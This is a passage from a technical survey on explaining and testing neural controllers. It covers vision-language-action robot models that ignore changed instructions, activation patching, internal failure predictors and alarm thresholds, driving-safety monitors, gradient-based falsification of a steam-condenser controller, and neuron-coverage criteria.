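A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and outputs motor commands. Developers typically start with a model trained on images and text, called the backbone, and train it further on robot demonstrations. π0.5 and GR00T also have an action expert, a second network that turns the backbone's activations into motor commands. Many vision-language-action models succeed in over 90% of trials on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms, but small changes to the scene can make them fail.

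In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) left the scene unchanged but edited the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within the arm's reach. They tested two vision-language-action models and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table shows which object the arm reached for.

| Setting | Model | Newly requested object | Original object |
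|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Yet Jiang and colleagues' linear probes on π0.5 and GR00T identified the newly requested object with almost perfect accuracy. The probes read the average activation over the words of the instruction, which include the object's name. They show that the network has kept the name, but not that it has connected the name to the right object in the image. The probe result alone therefore doesn't justify concluding that the models understand the request and that the fault lies in how they turn that understanding into action. Jiang and colleagues also say that their results do not establish a causal mechanism.

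Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) report a similar figure of over 99% in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, but their probe identified the type of prompt, such as a normal, empty or negated instruction, and not the requested object. Recognising a negated instruction also doesn't guarantee obeying it. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, measured how much an instruction affects a controller's action at a single moment. They gave OpenVLA, an open-source model, the same image with two different target names and compared the motor commands. They counted a change only if it was larger than 95% of the changes caused by harmless rewordings. OpenVLA's command changed by that much in 6.8% of 600 cases. Since about 5% of rewordings would pass the same test, the target's name had almost no measurable effect on the immediate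 command. The command changed in 42.7% of cases for Octo, a smaller model, so the problem varies between models.

#### Finding the pathway

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence about the cause in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. π0.5 usually went to where the requested object had been during training. By a strict count, it reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes.

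An instruction can influence π0.5's movements by two routes. The action expert can read the instruction directly, or it can read the image after the parts of the network that process the image have taken in the instruction. Zhang and colleagues blocked one route at a time.

| Route blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Direct | 64 of 200 |

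The route through the image therefore helps the arm find the object, while the direct route pulls it back towards the old place. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes lead to the same place in those scenes, so a standard test can't reveal the conflict.

The researchers turned this finding into a repair that needs no further training. At each step in generating a movement, they compute the model's prediction *v* and two more predictions, each with one route blocked. They then combine the three:

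corrected prediction = *v* + *a* × (*v* − *v* without the image route) − (*v* − *v* without the direct route)

The second term strengthens the effect of the image route, with *a* controlling how much, and the third removes the effect of the direct route. On a benchmark with moved objects, the arm reached the target in 52.6% of episodes after the repair, up from 22.0%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. The repair largely preserved performance on the original tasks.

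The same experiment shows that an engineer who looks only at attention weights can miss both a fault and the effect of repairing it. These weights measure how much one part of the network draws on another, and researchers often plot them over an image as a heat map. In π0.5, attention from the object's name followed the object to its new position, but the arm usually went to the old one. Blocking the direct route more than doubled the number of correct reaches but hardly changed the action expert's attention to the object.

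#### Which models have this fault?

The diagnosis fits π0.5 better than other models. In its predecessor, π0, attention did not follow the moved object, and blocking either route never made the arm reach it. This suggests π0 had already lost the ability to connect the name with the object. Three of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested went to the original task's location even when the instruction named something else. Even π0.5 failed to reach correctly in 136 of 200 episodes when the direct route was blocked.

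The kind of failure also depends on the instructions. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) sorts the failures of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on 90 tasks that were not in their fine-tuning data. In about half the failing instructions, the model misread a spatial phrase. For example, when asked for "the middle bowl", it took the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the one in the middle of the row. In another 22% to 25%, it picked the wrong object after a direct request, and in 22% to 23% it moved too far or with the wrong force. The classification is based on behaviour and includes mistakes that swapping object names would not expose.

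The models do respond to language, but an instruction can select a familiar movement without directing the arm to the right object. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set of tasks where the scene alone does not reveal the goal. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) reports that altered instructions made a robot model carry out other behaviours from its training, even when these did not satisfy the request.

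Patching experiments can separate which object a model selects from where it locates that object. In *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), changing the activations for the object's name can redirect the arm by making the model select a different object, while changing the activations for the image can redirect it by changing where the model locates the same object. An engineer could use this distinction to decide whether a model needs more varied instructions or more varied object positions.

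#### Copying one task into another

Grant and colleagues ran the largest set of interventions, covering six models and more than 420,000 simulated runs. They recorded a model's activations during one task, then copied them into the model's action expert while it faced a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the first task's path 99.6% of the time. Random changes of the same size had no such effect. With copied activations, the rate was only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA, a smaller model.

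The researchers repeated the test with a real arm. The copied activations made it perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position, the arm still went there in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on empty air. Without the copied activations, it went to the object.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace rather than as actions on an object. The evidence is less decisive than the percentages may make it seem. At every time step, they copied activations into the last two of the expert's 18 layers, immediately before the motor command. If those activations largely determine the command, copying them would reproduce the old movement regardless of what earlier layers had computed about the object. The full model can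 also use camera input, since it found the moved object when no activations were copied in.

### How much can inspection explain?

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the meanings that a single unit can combine, but their features can leave out information that matters for control. The controller π0.5 generates 50 movement steps at a time. When Grant and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations averaged over those steps and put the rebuilt activations back into the model, the controller's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The autoencoders had reproduced more than 95% of the variation in their training data, but averaging had removed the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. Autoencoders that kept the steps separate preserved most of the behaviour.

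A concept can also be spread over several features. In the same study, removing a single feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of concept and task combinations, which suggests that other features carried the same information. An engineer who deletes a "grasp" feature and sees no change therefore can't rule out that the controller uses it for grasping.

Some single units are still useful. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) chose groups of neurons in OpenVLA whose associated words related to "fast" or "slow". Activating the "fast" group moved the simulated arm 27.73% further on average than activating the "slow" group. The method needs no extra training data, which helps in robotics because data is expensive. The result shows that some labels correspond to real effects on movement, but the method doesn't identify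 which movements are unsafe.

The closed loop makes explanation harder still. Patching works best with two runs that differ in one respect, but once an action changes, everything the controller sees afterwards changes too. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, which studies a language model that operates websites and sometimes tries to use buttons that don't exist. Steering its activations in one direction corrected 85% of these errors but spoiled 7% of valid actions. The researchers still couldn't say why the errors occurred. Intervening on particular components fixed at most 8.9% of them, and the steering direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

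#### The labour involved

Researchers inspected all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by hand, and 21 channels remained difficult to interpret. They built on earlier probe studies of the same type of network and describe their result as partial. π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters, more than 2,000 times as many as the Sokoban network.

Hand inspection does not scale to large numbers of features. At an assumed ten minutes per channel, inspecting 96 channels takes 16 hours. If an autoencoder rewrites one layer's 1,000 activations as 8,000 features, inspecting them at the same rate would take about 1,300 hours, or eight months of full-time work. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 autoencoders. They used automatic scoring to find features linked to 79 concepts, then tested features by running the robot models. Automatic scoring reduces the manual work, but testing the features requires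 additional simulations.

#### From complete to useful explanations

One reply to these objections is that an incomplete explanation can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues did not explain most of π0.5's computation, but they identified two routes with opposite effects and more than doubled its success with moved objects. Such an explanation should be judged by whether the intervention based on it improves behaviour on new tests.

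In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the dangers of using internal inspection for safety. They also consider it unclear whether current inspection methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

Researchers still pursue both complete and partial explanations. Barez and colleagues describe six research orientations, including ambitious interpretability, in which researchers seek a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and pragmatic interpretability, in which they work on safety interventions and use proxy tasks to guide them. A controller's engineers may need only the pragmatic kind for some purposes. To build a monitor, for example, they need a signal that reliably comes before a failure, but they don't need to explain the whole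 network.

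## Can internal signals warn of a failure before it happens?

A failure predictor is a small model that turns a controller's activations during a run into a score for how likely the run is to fail. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can stop, back up or ask a person for help.

### Building a predictor

Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built failure predictors for three vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. Their method has four steps:

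1. Run the controller many times and label each run as a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark the moment at which a failed run went wrong.
2. Record the activations of the model's last layer throughout each run.
3. Train a small network to turn the activations so far into a score. In one version, the network gives each step a number between 0 and 1 and adds the numbers up, so the score of a failing run should climb quickly.
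4. Choose an alarm threshold using successful runs that the network did not train on.

Training the predictor takes less than a minute, and computing its score adds less than a millisecond per step. The tests covered two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and a real robot arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth. For each real task, the researchers collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs. They kept some tasks out of training in each setting to test the predictor on new ones.

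The usual measure of a failure predictor is its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

| Predictor | Simulation, familiar tasks | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (step-by-step version) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
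| Distance to activations from earlier runs | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.71 | 0.71 | – | – |

The last row covers scores computed only from the model's outputs. On new tasks, output-based scores narrowly beat SAFE in two of the four simulated settings, but sampling ten actions at every step made π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

Differences in run length can distort such tests. In LIBERO, a successful run ends when the robot finishes the task, while a failed one continues to the time limit, so a predictor that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by scoring all runs of a task at the step where the shortest one ended. They also found that SAFE could flag 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these predictions probably reflect the difficulty of the task or starting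 scene rather than a mistake in progress.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Conformal prediction is a way of choosing a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. In the simplest version, an engineer takes 99 successful runs, sorts their highest scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 90th. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 10% chance of landing above the threshold. SAFE uses a more elaborate version in which the threshold changes during the run.

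The method works for any distribution of scores, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new runs would not change their joint probabilities. A new task or a change in lighting can break this assumption. When Gu and colleagues set thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones, SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. The guarantee also doesn't cover missed failures. A predictor that gave every run a random score would satisfy it but catch only 10% of failures.

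In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) found that how well a probe detected approaching failure depended on how the camera image was altered. They covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%, and trained a linear probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs of this kind, the probe distinguished those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. When the researchers shifted the image instead, the AUROC was 0.689. Even the higher figure may be inflated, because the test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs.

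Mahato and Ren set their threshold so that about 5% of steps in undisturbed runs would exceed it. This still produced 3.32 separate warnings per run on average. Because a low rate per step can still mean several interruptions per run, a threshold for a long task needs to limit false alarms over the whole run, as SAFE's does.

### The point of no return

A warning can come before a run ends and still be too late to help. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, compared the timing of warnings with the moment when failure becomes unavoidable. They ran OpenVLA 500 times on LIBERO-10, using 50 starting states for each of its ten tasks. It succeeded in 51.6% of runs, and the rest reached the 520-step limit and counted as failures.

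To find out when a failed run could still have succeeded, the researchers restored the simulator to saved moments and let OpenVLA continue four times from each, with some randomness in its actions. They defined the point of no return as the first tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 10%. With four attempts per moment, this means that no attempt succeeded from that moment or any later one tested.

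Their predictor averages OpenVLA's activations over the last 40 steps and converts the average into a probability of failure. One version uses the raw activations, and the other uses 2,048 features from a sparse autoencoder. Over whole runs, the AUROC was 0.80 for raw activations and 0.81 for features. Before the point of no return, it was 0.65 for raw activations (95% interval 0.57 to 0.74) and 0.71 for features (0.62 to 0.79). These intervals overlap widely, so the experiment does not establish that the features give better early warnings.

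Some tasks are harder than others, so it is also unclear how much of this result comes from detecting an upcoming mistake. OpenVLA succeeded in 80% of runs at putting a book in a caddy, but in only 12% at putting two moka pots on a stove. A predictor that scored each run only by its task's failure rate would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 runs. The comparison is inexact because the early-warning figures come from a smaller set of runs with only 25 failures, but it suggests that a predictor could reach 0.71 mostly by recognising difficult tasks.

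Individual features have the same problem. For three of the four features most strongly linked to failure, the 30 runs with the highest activation all came from the two-moka-pot task. For each of these features, 29 of the 30 runs failed, but about 26 failures in 30 runs is normal for that task. Feature 480 is more informative because its top 30 runs came from four tasks, and 29 of those runs failed. In the moka-pot runs, it was active when the arm had stalled beside a pot. Rogers and colleagues treat such features as markers of failure rather than causes.

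The alarm threshold involves a trade-off. The next table counts a warning as useful if it came before the point of no return.

| Threshold (predicted chance of failure) | Successful runs with a false alarm | Failures with a useful warning | Median time from useful warning to point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 70% | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 90% | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

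The point of no return is a rough estimate. If one of four attempts succeeds, the true chance of success could be from about 5% to 70%. Attempts that start late may also fail only because time runs out. The estimate applies only to OpenVLA, so a person who took over the arm might still rescue the task after that point.

### When failures are rare

In the experiment, nearly half of all runs failed. A controller that is ready for use should fail much less often, and then most alarms will be false even if the predictor works just as well. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *d* the share of failures with a useful warning, and *f* the share of successful runs with a false alarm. Leaving out alarms that come too late, the share of alarms that are useful is

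*d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

With the strictest threshold, *d* is 0.33 and *f* is 0.14. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Useful warnings | False alarms | Share of alarms that are useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.4% (as in the experiment) | 1,597 | 722 | 69% |
| 10% | 330 | 1,260 | 21% |
| 1% | 33 | 1,386 | 2.3% |
| 0.1% | 3 | 1,399 | 0.2% |

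If 1% of runs fail, an operator would respond to about 43 alarms for each useful one. Lowering the threshold to 50% would raise that to about 70. For half the alarms to be useful at the strict threshold's detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 14% to 0.33%, or one in 300 successful runs. The experiment was too small to measure such a low rate, because its test set had only 44 successful runs. Even if none had raised an alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate would have been about 7%.

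### Internal and external monitors for driving

A monitor can predict some of a driving network's failures from camera images alone, without using the network's activations. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) introduced SelfOracle, which trains a network to rebuild images from normal drives and treats a badly rebuilt image as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. In 72 simulations, SelfOracle anticipated 77% of crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions.

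In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared SelfOracle with three other monitors on the same 265 failures of a lane-keeping network. ThirdEye computes heat maps of the image regions that influence the steering and checks them for unusual changes. Monte Carlo dropout reruns the network with randomly chosen units switched off and measures how much the steering varies. A deep ensemble compares the steering commands of several copies of the network, each trained from different random starting weights.

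Some failures happened in unfamiliar weather, and others happened in normal weather because the researchers had deliberately used badly trained networks. The table averages results for warnings one, two and three seconds ahead.

| Monitor | Failures caught, severe weather | Failures caught, milder weather | Failures caught, faulty network | Correct alarms, all conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle (camera images) | 95% | 84% | 57% | 60% |
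| ThirdEye (heat maps) | 94% | 75% | 95% | 24% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 passes | 96% | 83% | 95% | 37% |
| Deep ensemble, 5 networks | 100% | 89% | 92% | 78% |

SelfOracle did well when the images were unusual, but it missed many failures of faulty networks in sunny scenes, which look normal. ThirdEye detected nearly all of those failures, but it raised many false alarms and took about 100 times as long per image as an ensemble.

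The ensemble was the best monitor overall, but it is weak evidence that a network's activations can warn of failure. It compares the outputs of several networks, which Grewal and colleagues trained separately from the ones that had failed. Its success shows the value of running other networks on the same image.

Two studies from 2026 test activations more directly, with different results. In *SRP*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three end-to-end driving networks in closed-loop simulation. The probes use the networks' internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map to predict whether the car will collide, commit a traffic violation or leave its route within two seconds. On DriveTransformer, one of the three networks, the probe's AUROC was 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a monitor that measures how much the planned path and controls change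 from moment to moment. The probes also had the higher AUROC on the other two networks.

The probe's advantage was less reliable when the researchers fixed the alarm thresholds in advance, as a real system must. On DriveTransformer, the probe warned of 44% of failures, compared with 60% for the output-based monitor, though the probe still did better on the other two networks. Around 5% of ordinary frames triggered a false alarm in these tests, or about three minutes in every hour of driving.

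Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, gave the external monitor more information. Their monitors predicted when the path planned by VAD, one of the three networks in Liang's study, would average more than 2 m from a human driver's path. A monitor using VAD's internal planning features had an AUROC of 0.868. A monitor using the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned path had 0.924, and one using both sets of inputs had 0.917. The pattern was similar for predicting when the planned path would touch the edge of the road, with 0.780 for internal features, 0.818 for external information and 0.802 for both.

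Whether internal features outperform an external monitor can depend on what information that monitor uses. In a related test that also counted collisions as failures, the internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than the car's motion (0.753) or the planned path (0.815), each combined with the driving command, but lower than all three together (0.900). Part of the advantage of Liang's probes may therefore come from comparing them with monitors that had too little external information. However, the results of Advani and colleagues come from recorded drives, and distance from a human path predicts closed-loop safety poorly. An engineer choosing a monitor should first build a strong external one, then test in closed loop whether adding activations improves it.

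### Choosing which runs to simulate further

False alarms matter less in testing, where they waste computing time instead of interrupting a robot. Suppose a tester starts 10,000 simulations, of which 1% would fail, and continues only those that raise an alarm at the strict threshold from the OpenVLA experiment. The 1,419 or more flagged runs would include at least 33 failures, compared with about 14 in a random selection of 1,419. That is a useful gain, but the tester could miss up to 67 failures. As with any directed search, the failure rate among the selected runs would also be higher than the rate among all runs.

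Testers can also use a predictor to choose where to restart a simulation. Rogers and colleagues restarted around alarms and sudden rises in the failure score, running 3,509 continuations from 838 saved moments. Of the sudden rises, 83% came when OpenVLA already had little or no chance of recovering. To see how a failure begins, a tester should therefore restart well before the rise.

External signals can also serve this purpose. In the InterFuser tests described earlier, SelfOracle's score and predicted near misses were both better than random choice for selecting moments.

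### Failures unlike those in the training data

The main limit of these predictors is that most of them learn from past failures, and a good controller produces few. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used between 92 and 120 failures just to calibrate its alarms. At a failure rate of 1%, collecting 92 failures would take about 9,200 runs. A falsification search can produce failures faster, but the predictor then learns only the kinds of failure the search finds.

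The same study also tried to predict the type of failure. On a real robot, its probe identified the right type in 54% to 57% of cases on familiar tasks, depending on how the researchers labelled the training data. On new tasks, its accuracy fell to 16% to 22%, no better than guessing among five types. One response is to vary the data more, as *SAFECAST* (2026) does by changing the runs used to train SAFE and set its threshold.

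Another response is to learn what normal progress looks like. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, trained a linear probe on successful runs of π0.5 to estimate how much of the task remains. Their monitor compares this estimate with the time that has passed:

delay = estimated share remaining − (1 − time elapsed / usual time for the task)

If a task usually takes 200 steps, half of it should remain at step 100. If the probe estimates at that step that 0.8 of the task remains, the delay is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm once the delay passes a threshold.

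The researchers tested whether the progress monitor could distinguish normal runs from runs with blurred, noisy, discoloured or partly covered images. It achieved an AUROC of 0.960 without training on any of these disturbances, while SAFE achieved 0.894 on two of them after training on the other two. On new tasks, SAFE scored higher, at 0.917 against 0.851.

The progress monitor can also miss failures. When Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the object named in the instruction, the probe's estimate hardly changed, so a robot that fetches the wrong object at normal speed would seem to be on schedule. The researchers trained another probe on altered instructions, and it did respond to them, but it explained only 33% of the variation in progress, down from 95%.

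## Does access to internals make the search better?

Each simulation gives a black-box search one robustness value. With access to gradients, a search can also calculate which change to the input should lower that value. Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran the best-controlled test of whether this helps, running the same search methods on the same system with and without gradients.

The system is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. The search controls only the steam flow, which may vary between 3.99 and 4.01. The requirement covers the last 5 seconds of a 35-second run:

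always[30,35] (pressure ≥ 87 and pressure ≤ 87.5)

The robustness value is the distance from the pressure to the nearer limit at the worst moment, so it can't exceed 0.25.

### Passing a gradient back through a run

Unlike Kötz and colleagues, who smooth the minimum over time, Yaghoubi and Fainekos keep the exact minimum and work backwards from the critical moment that determines it:

1. They simulate a run and find the critical moment *t\** and the nearest point *z\** at which the state would reach the limit.
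2. They calculate the gap at that moment, λ(*t\**) = *x*(*t\**) − *z\**, where *x* is the state of the system.
3. They carry the gap back to the start of the run with the equation: rate of change of λ = −*A*ᵀλ.
4. They change the input at each moment *t* in proportion to −*B*ᵀλ(*t*), keep it within the permitted range, and simulate again.

The matrix *A* describes how the state's rate of change depends on the state itself, and *B* describes how it depends on the input. The superscript T means that the matrix's rows and columns are swapped. Simulink calculates both matrices at sampled times during the run. The state includes the network's memory, so the gradient passes through the controller as well as the plant.

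In an invented example with one state variable, *A* = −0.5 and *B* = 1, suppose the state is 0.2 above the limit at the critical moment. Then λ is 0.2 at that moment, 0.12 one second earlier and 0.03 four seconds earlier. The method lowers the input most just before the critical moment, because the effect of an earlier change has more time to die away. One simulation and one backward calculation give the direction in which to change the whole input signal.

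Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran each search 50 times, for up to 60 seconds per run. The combined versions switched to gradient descent whenever random sampling failed to improve 50 times in a row, or simulated annealing failed 30 times in a row.

| | Random sampling | Simulated annealing | Random sampling with gradients | Annealing with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a violation | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
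| Average simulations | 600 | 600 | 87 | 62 |
| Average lowest robustness value | 0.084 | 0.050 | −0.0018 | −0.0016 |
| Average time | over 60 s | over 60 s | 15.8 s | 13.1 s |

Computing gradients takes extra time. The combined searches took about 0.2 seconds per simulation, roughly twice as long as the others, but they needed so few simulations that they finished much sooner.

Gradient descent on its own found no violation. Starting from three constant inputs, it reduced robustness from 0.17–0.24 to 0.0002–0.0003 and then stopped. It probably stopped because the method targets the nearest point on the limit rather than a point beyond it, so its corrections shrink as the gap closes. Random sampling or annealing can supply a different starting point from which the descent crosses the limit.

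The violations were also very small. A value of −0.0018 means the pressure left its permitted band by less than 0.4% of the band's width. On a second system, with a feed-forward controller, gradient descent alone found a violation of less than one millionth. An engineer would have to decide whether such a violation matters or is within the simulator's numerical error.

### The condenser in later competitions

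The condenser has been a competition benchmark since 2019. No tool in the 2026 results from Khandait and colleagues broke its requirement, but none of those tools uses gradients of the system itself. Some earlier entrants did break it, according to the *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* and *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report*, all by Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues. The table shows the most informative results. Each trial had a limit of 300 simulations.

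| Year | Tool | Gradients of the system? | Form of the steam-flow input | Trials with a violation | Average simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | S-TaLiRo | Yes | Any shape | 50 of 50 | 62 |
| 2019 | falsify | No | New value every 0.1 s | 0 of 50 | – |
| 2020 | zlscheck | Yes | New value every 0.2 s | 50 of 50 | 2.1 |
| 2020 | zlscheck | Yes | 20 equal segments | 0 of 50 | – |
| 2021 | Breach | No | Pulses | 48 of 50 | 129 |
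| 2021 | Breach | No | 20 equal segments | 0 of 50 | – |

The S-TaLiRo result is not independent evidence. It comes from Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method, and its average of 62.26 simulations matches theirs to the second decimal place, so the two results probably come from the same runs.

The Breach result shows that a search can succeed without gradients if its inputs have a suitable shape. Breach generated regular pulses and varied only their period and delay, so it had far fewer numbers to search than the falsify tool, which could set a new value every tenth of a second. Gradients let the other two tools find a suitable shape without an engineer choosing it in advance. The 2021 report's text assigns Breach's pulses to the fixed input format, but its results table lists them under the free format. The table is probably right, because pulses with an adjustable delay don't generally fit 20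 equal segments.

Gradients didn't help zlscheck when the input had to stay constant within each of 20 segments, or 1.75 seconds at a time. There may be no violation to find in that format, which would explain the zeros in 2026. ARIsTEO is the only tool with a reported violation there. Its 2020 results listed success on the first simulation in all 50 trials, in both formats, but its 2021 results, after changes to the tool, listed no violations in either. With free inputs, violations probably exist and the tools missed them in 2026. Ernst (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022*, also lists no violation of the condenser's requirement with free inputs, even though the competition didn't limit the number of simulations that year.

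Even the successes need some caution. The organisers began checking submitted inputs in 2021. To allow for numerical differences between computers, they accepted a reported condenser violation if the recomputed robustness value was below 0.05, even if it was positive. That tolerance is about 30 times the size of the violations in the original study. The checker confirmed the one condenser input that Breach's developers submitted for checking, but it would also have accepted an input that came close to violating the requirement without doing so.

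### Where gradients stop helping

A gradient describes the effect of a small change. In a car with an automatic gearbox, a gradient taken in second gear shows how the car would respond if it stayed in second, but not what would happen after a shift to third. Yaghoubi and Fainekos's method also needs smooth activation functions, so it doesn't directly cover networks built from the common ReLU unit, whose output is zero for negative inputs and rises linearly for positive ones. They suggest that their earlier work on systems with discrete switches could extend the method.

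zlscheck was designed to handle switches directly. Its developers rewrote every benchmark in the programming language Zélus so that the tool could calculate gradients through the whole program. For the gear requirements and the chasing cars benchmark, zlscheck picks a possible switch at random and uses gradients to push the system towards it. After the switch, it picks another. The requirement doesn't guide this search, and zlscheck only checks afterwards whether the run broke it.

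The next table compares zlscheck with S-TaLiRo, which did not use gradients on these requirements. Both used the fixed input format. The average number of simulations is in brackets.

| Requirement | zlscheck, trials out of 50 | S-TaLiRo, trials out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Car speed stays below 120 (AT1) | 50 (2.3) | 50 (170) |
| Gap between the last two of five cars (CC4) | 32 (125) | 0 |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the car stays below 65 (AT6c) | 2 (262) | 42 (198) |
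| Error in the air-fuel ratio stays small (AFC29) | 0 | 50 (13) |
| Wind-turbine blades follow the commanded angle (WT4) | 0 | 50 (12) |

Gradients work well on AT1 because more throttle steadily raises the car's speed. They don't remove the scale problem in AT6c. When the engine speed determines the robustness value, the gradient shows only how to slow the engine.

The competition reports don't explain the failures on AFC29 and WT4. The rewritten models could be part of the cause. An engineer who rewrites a simulator to obtain gradients risks searching a slightly different system, and the developers discarded any counterexample that did not also break the requirement in the original Simulink model.

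The simulation counts for zlscheck are also questionable. For the magnet controller with the stricter tolerance, it needed 1.3 simulations on average in the fixed format. Its first input is random, so that input alone must have broken the requirement in at least 70% of trials. In the 2026 competition, random sampling in the same format needed 277 simulations on average. Either the rewritten magnet model was much easier to break, or zlscheck counted simulations differently.

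Many simulators can't provide gradients. A tester can then estimate them by changing one number in the input at a time and rerunning the simulation. For an input with 20 segments, this takes 20 extra simulations per step instead of one backward calculation. Yaghoubi and Fainekos note that their method can work with such estimates, so a tester with black-box access can get some of the benefit of gradients but needs more simulations. For slow simulators with realistic images, a stand-in model can supply the gradients, as in Seyam's attacks on driving planners, but the search then depends on how closely the stand-in matches the real system.

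Larger networks are not necessarily an obstacle. Simulink calculates *A* and *B* block by block, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of ordinary layers. Memory is a bigger constraint, because the size of the matrices grows with the square of the number of state variables.

### Does activating more units find more failures?

zlscheck moves a system through its gears to make it show as many kinds of behaviour as possible. Neuron coverage applies this idea to the network. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *DeepXplore*, by analogy with code coverage, which software testers use to check that their tests have run every line of a program. Neuron coverage is the share of units whose activation rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test.

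The analogy is weak because every unit in an ordinary network takes part in the calculation for every input. What matters is usually the combination of activations. Consider an invented cruise-control network with four units:

| Unit | Active when | Test 1: 20 m to spare, lead car pulling away | Test 2: 5 m too close, lead car getting closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car has distance to spare | Active | – |
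| 2 | The car is too close | – | Active |
| 3 | The lead car is pulling away | Active | – |
| 4 | The lead car is getting closer | – | Active |

Two tests give 100% coverage, but a tester who stopped there would never try the case where early braking matters most, in which a car still has distance to spare but is closing fast.

Studies of larger networks have also found that coverage is a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada et al. generated tests to increase coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and made the inputs less natural. Yan et al. found no dependable link between a network's coverage and its quality in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (2020). Both studies tested networks on individual inputs, so they don't settle how useful coverage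 is in a closed loop.

#### Adding time

In a closed loop, a controller runs hundreds of times in a single trajectory, and ordinary neuron coverage ignores the order of those runs. *FalsifAI* (2023) introduces eight coverage criteria that take time into account. They cover three kinds of behaviour, illustrated here with the cruise controller:

- **Activation at some time:** a unit becomes active at some point during the run.
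- **Continuous activation:** a unit stays active for a set duration, such as ten commands in a row. A unit linked to braking might do this only during a long emergency stop.
- **Change in activation:** a unit's activation changes between one moment and another, for example when the lead car brakes suddenly.

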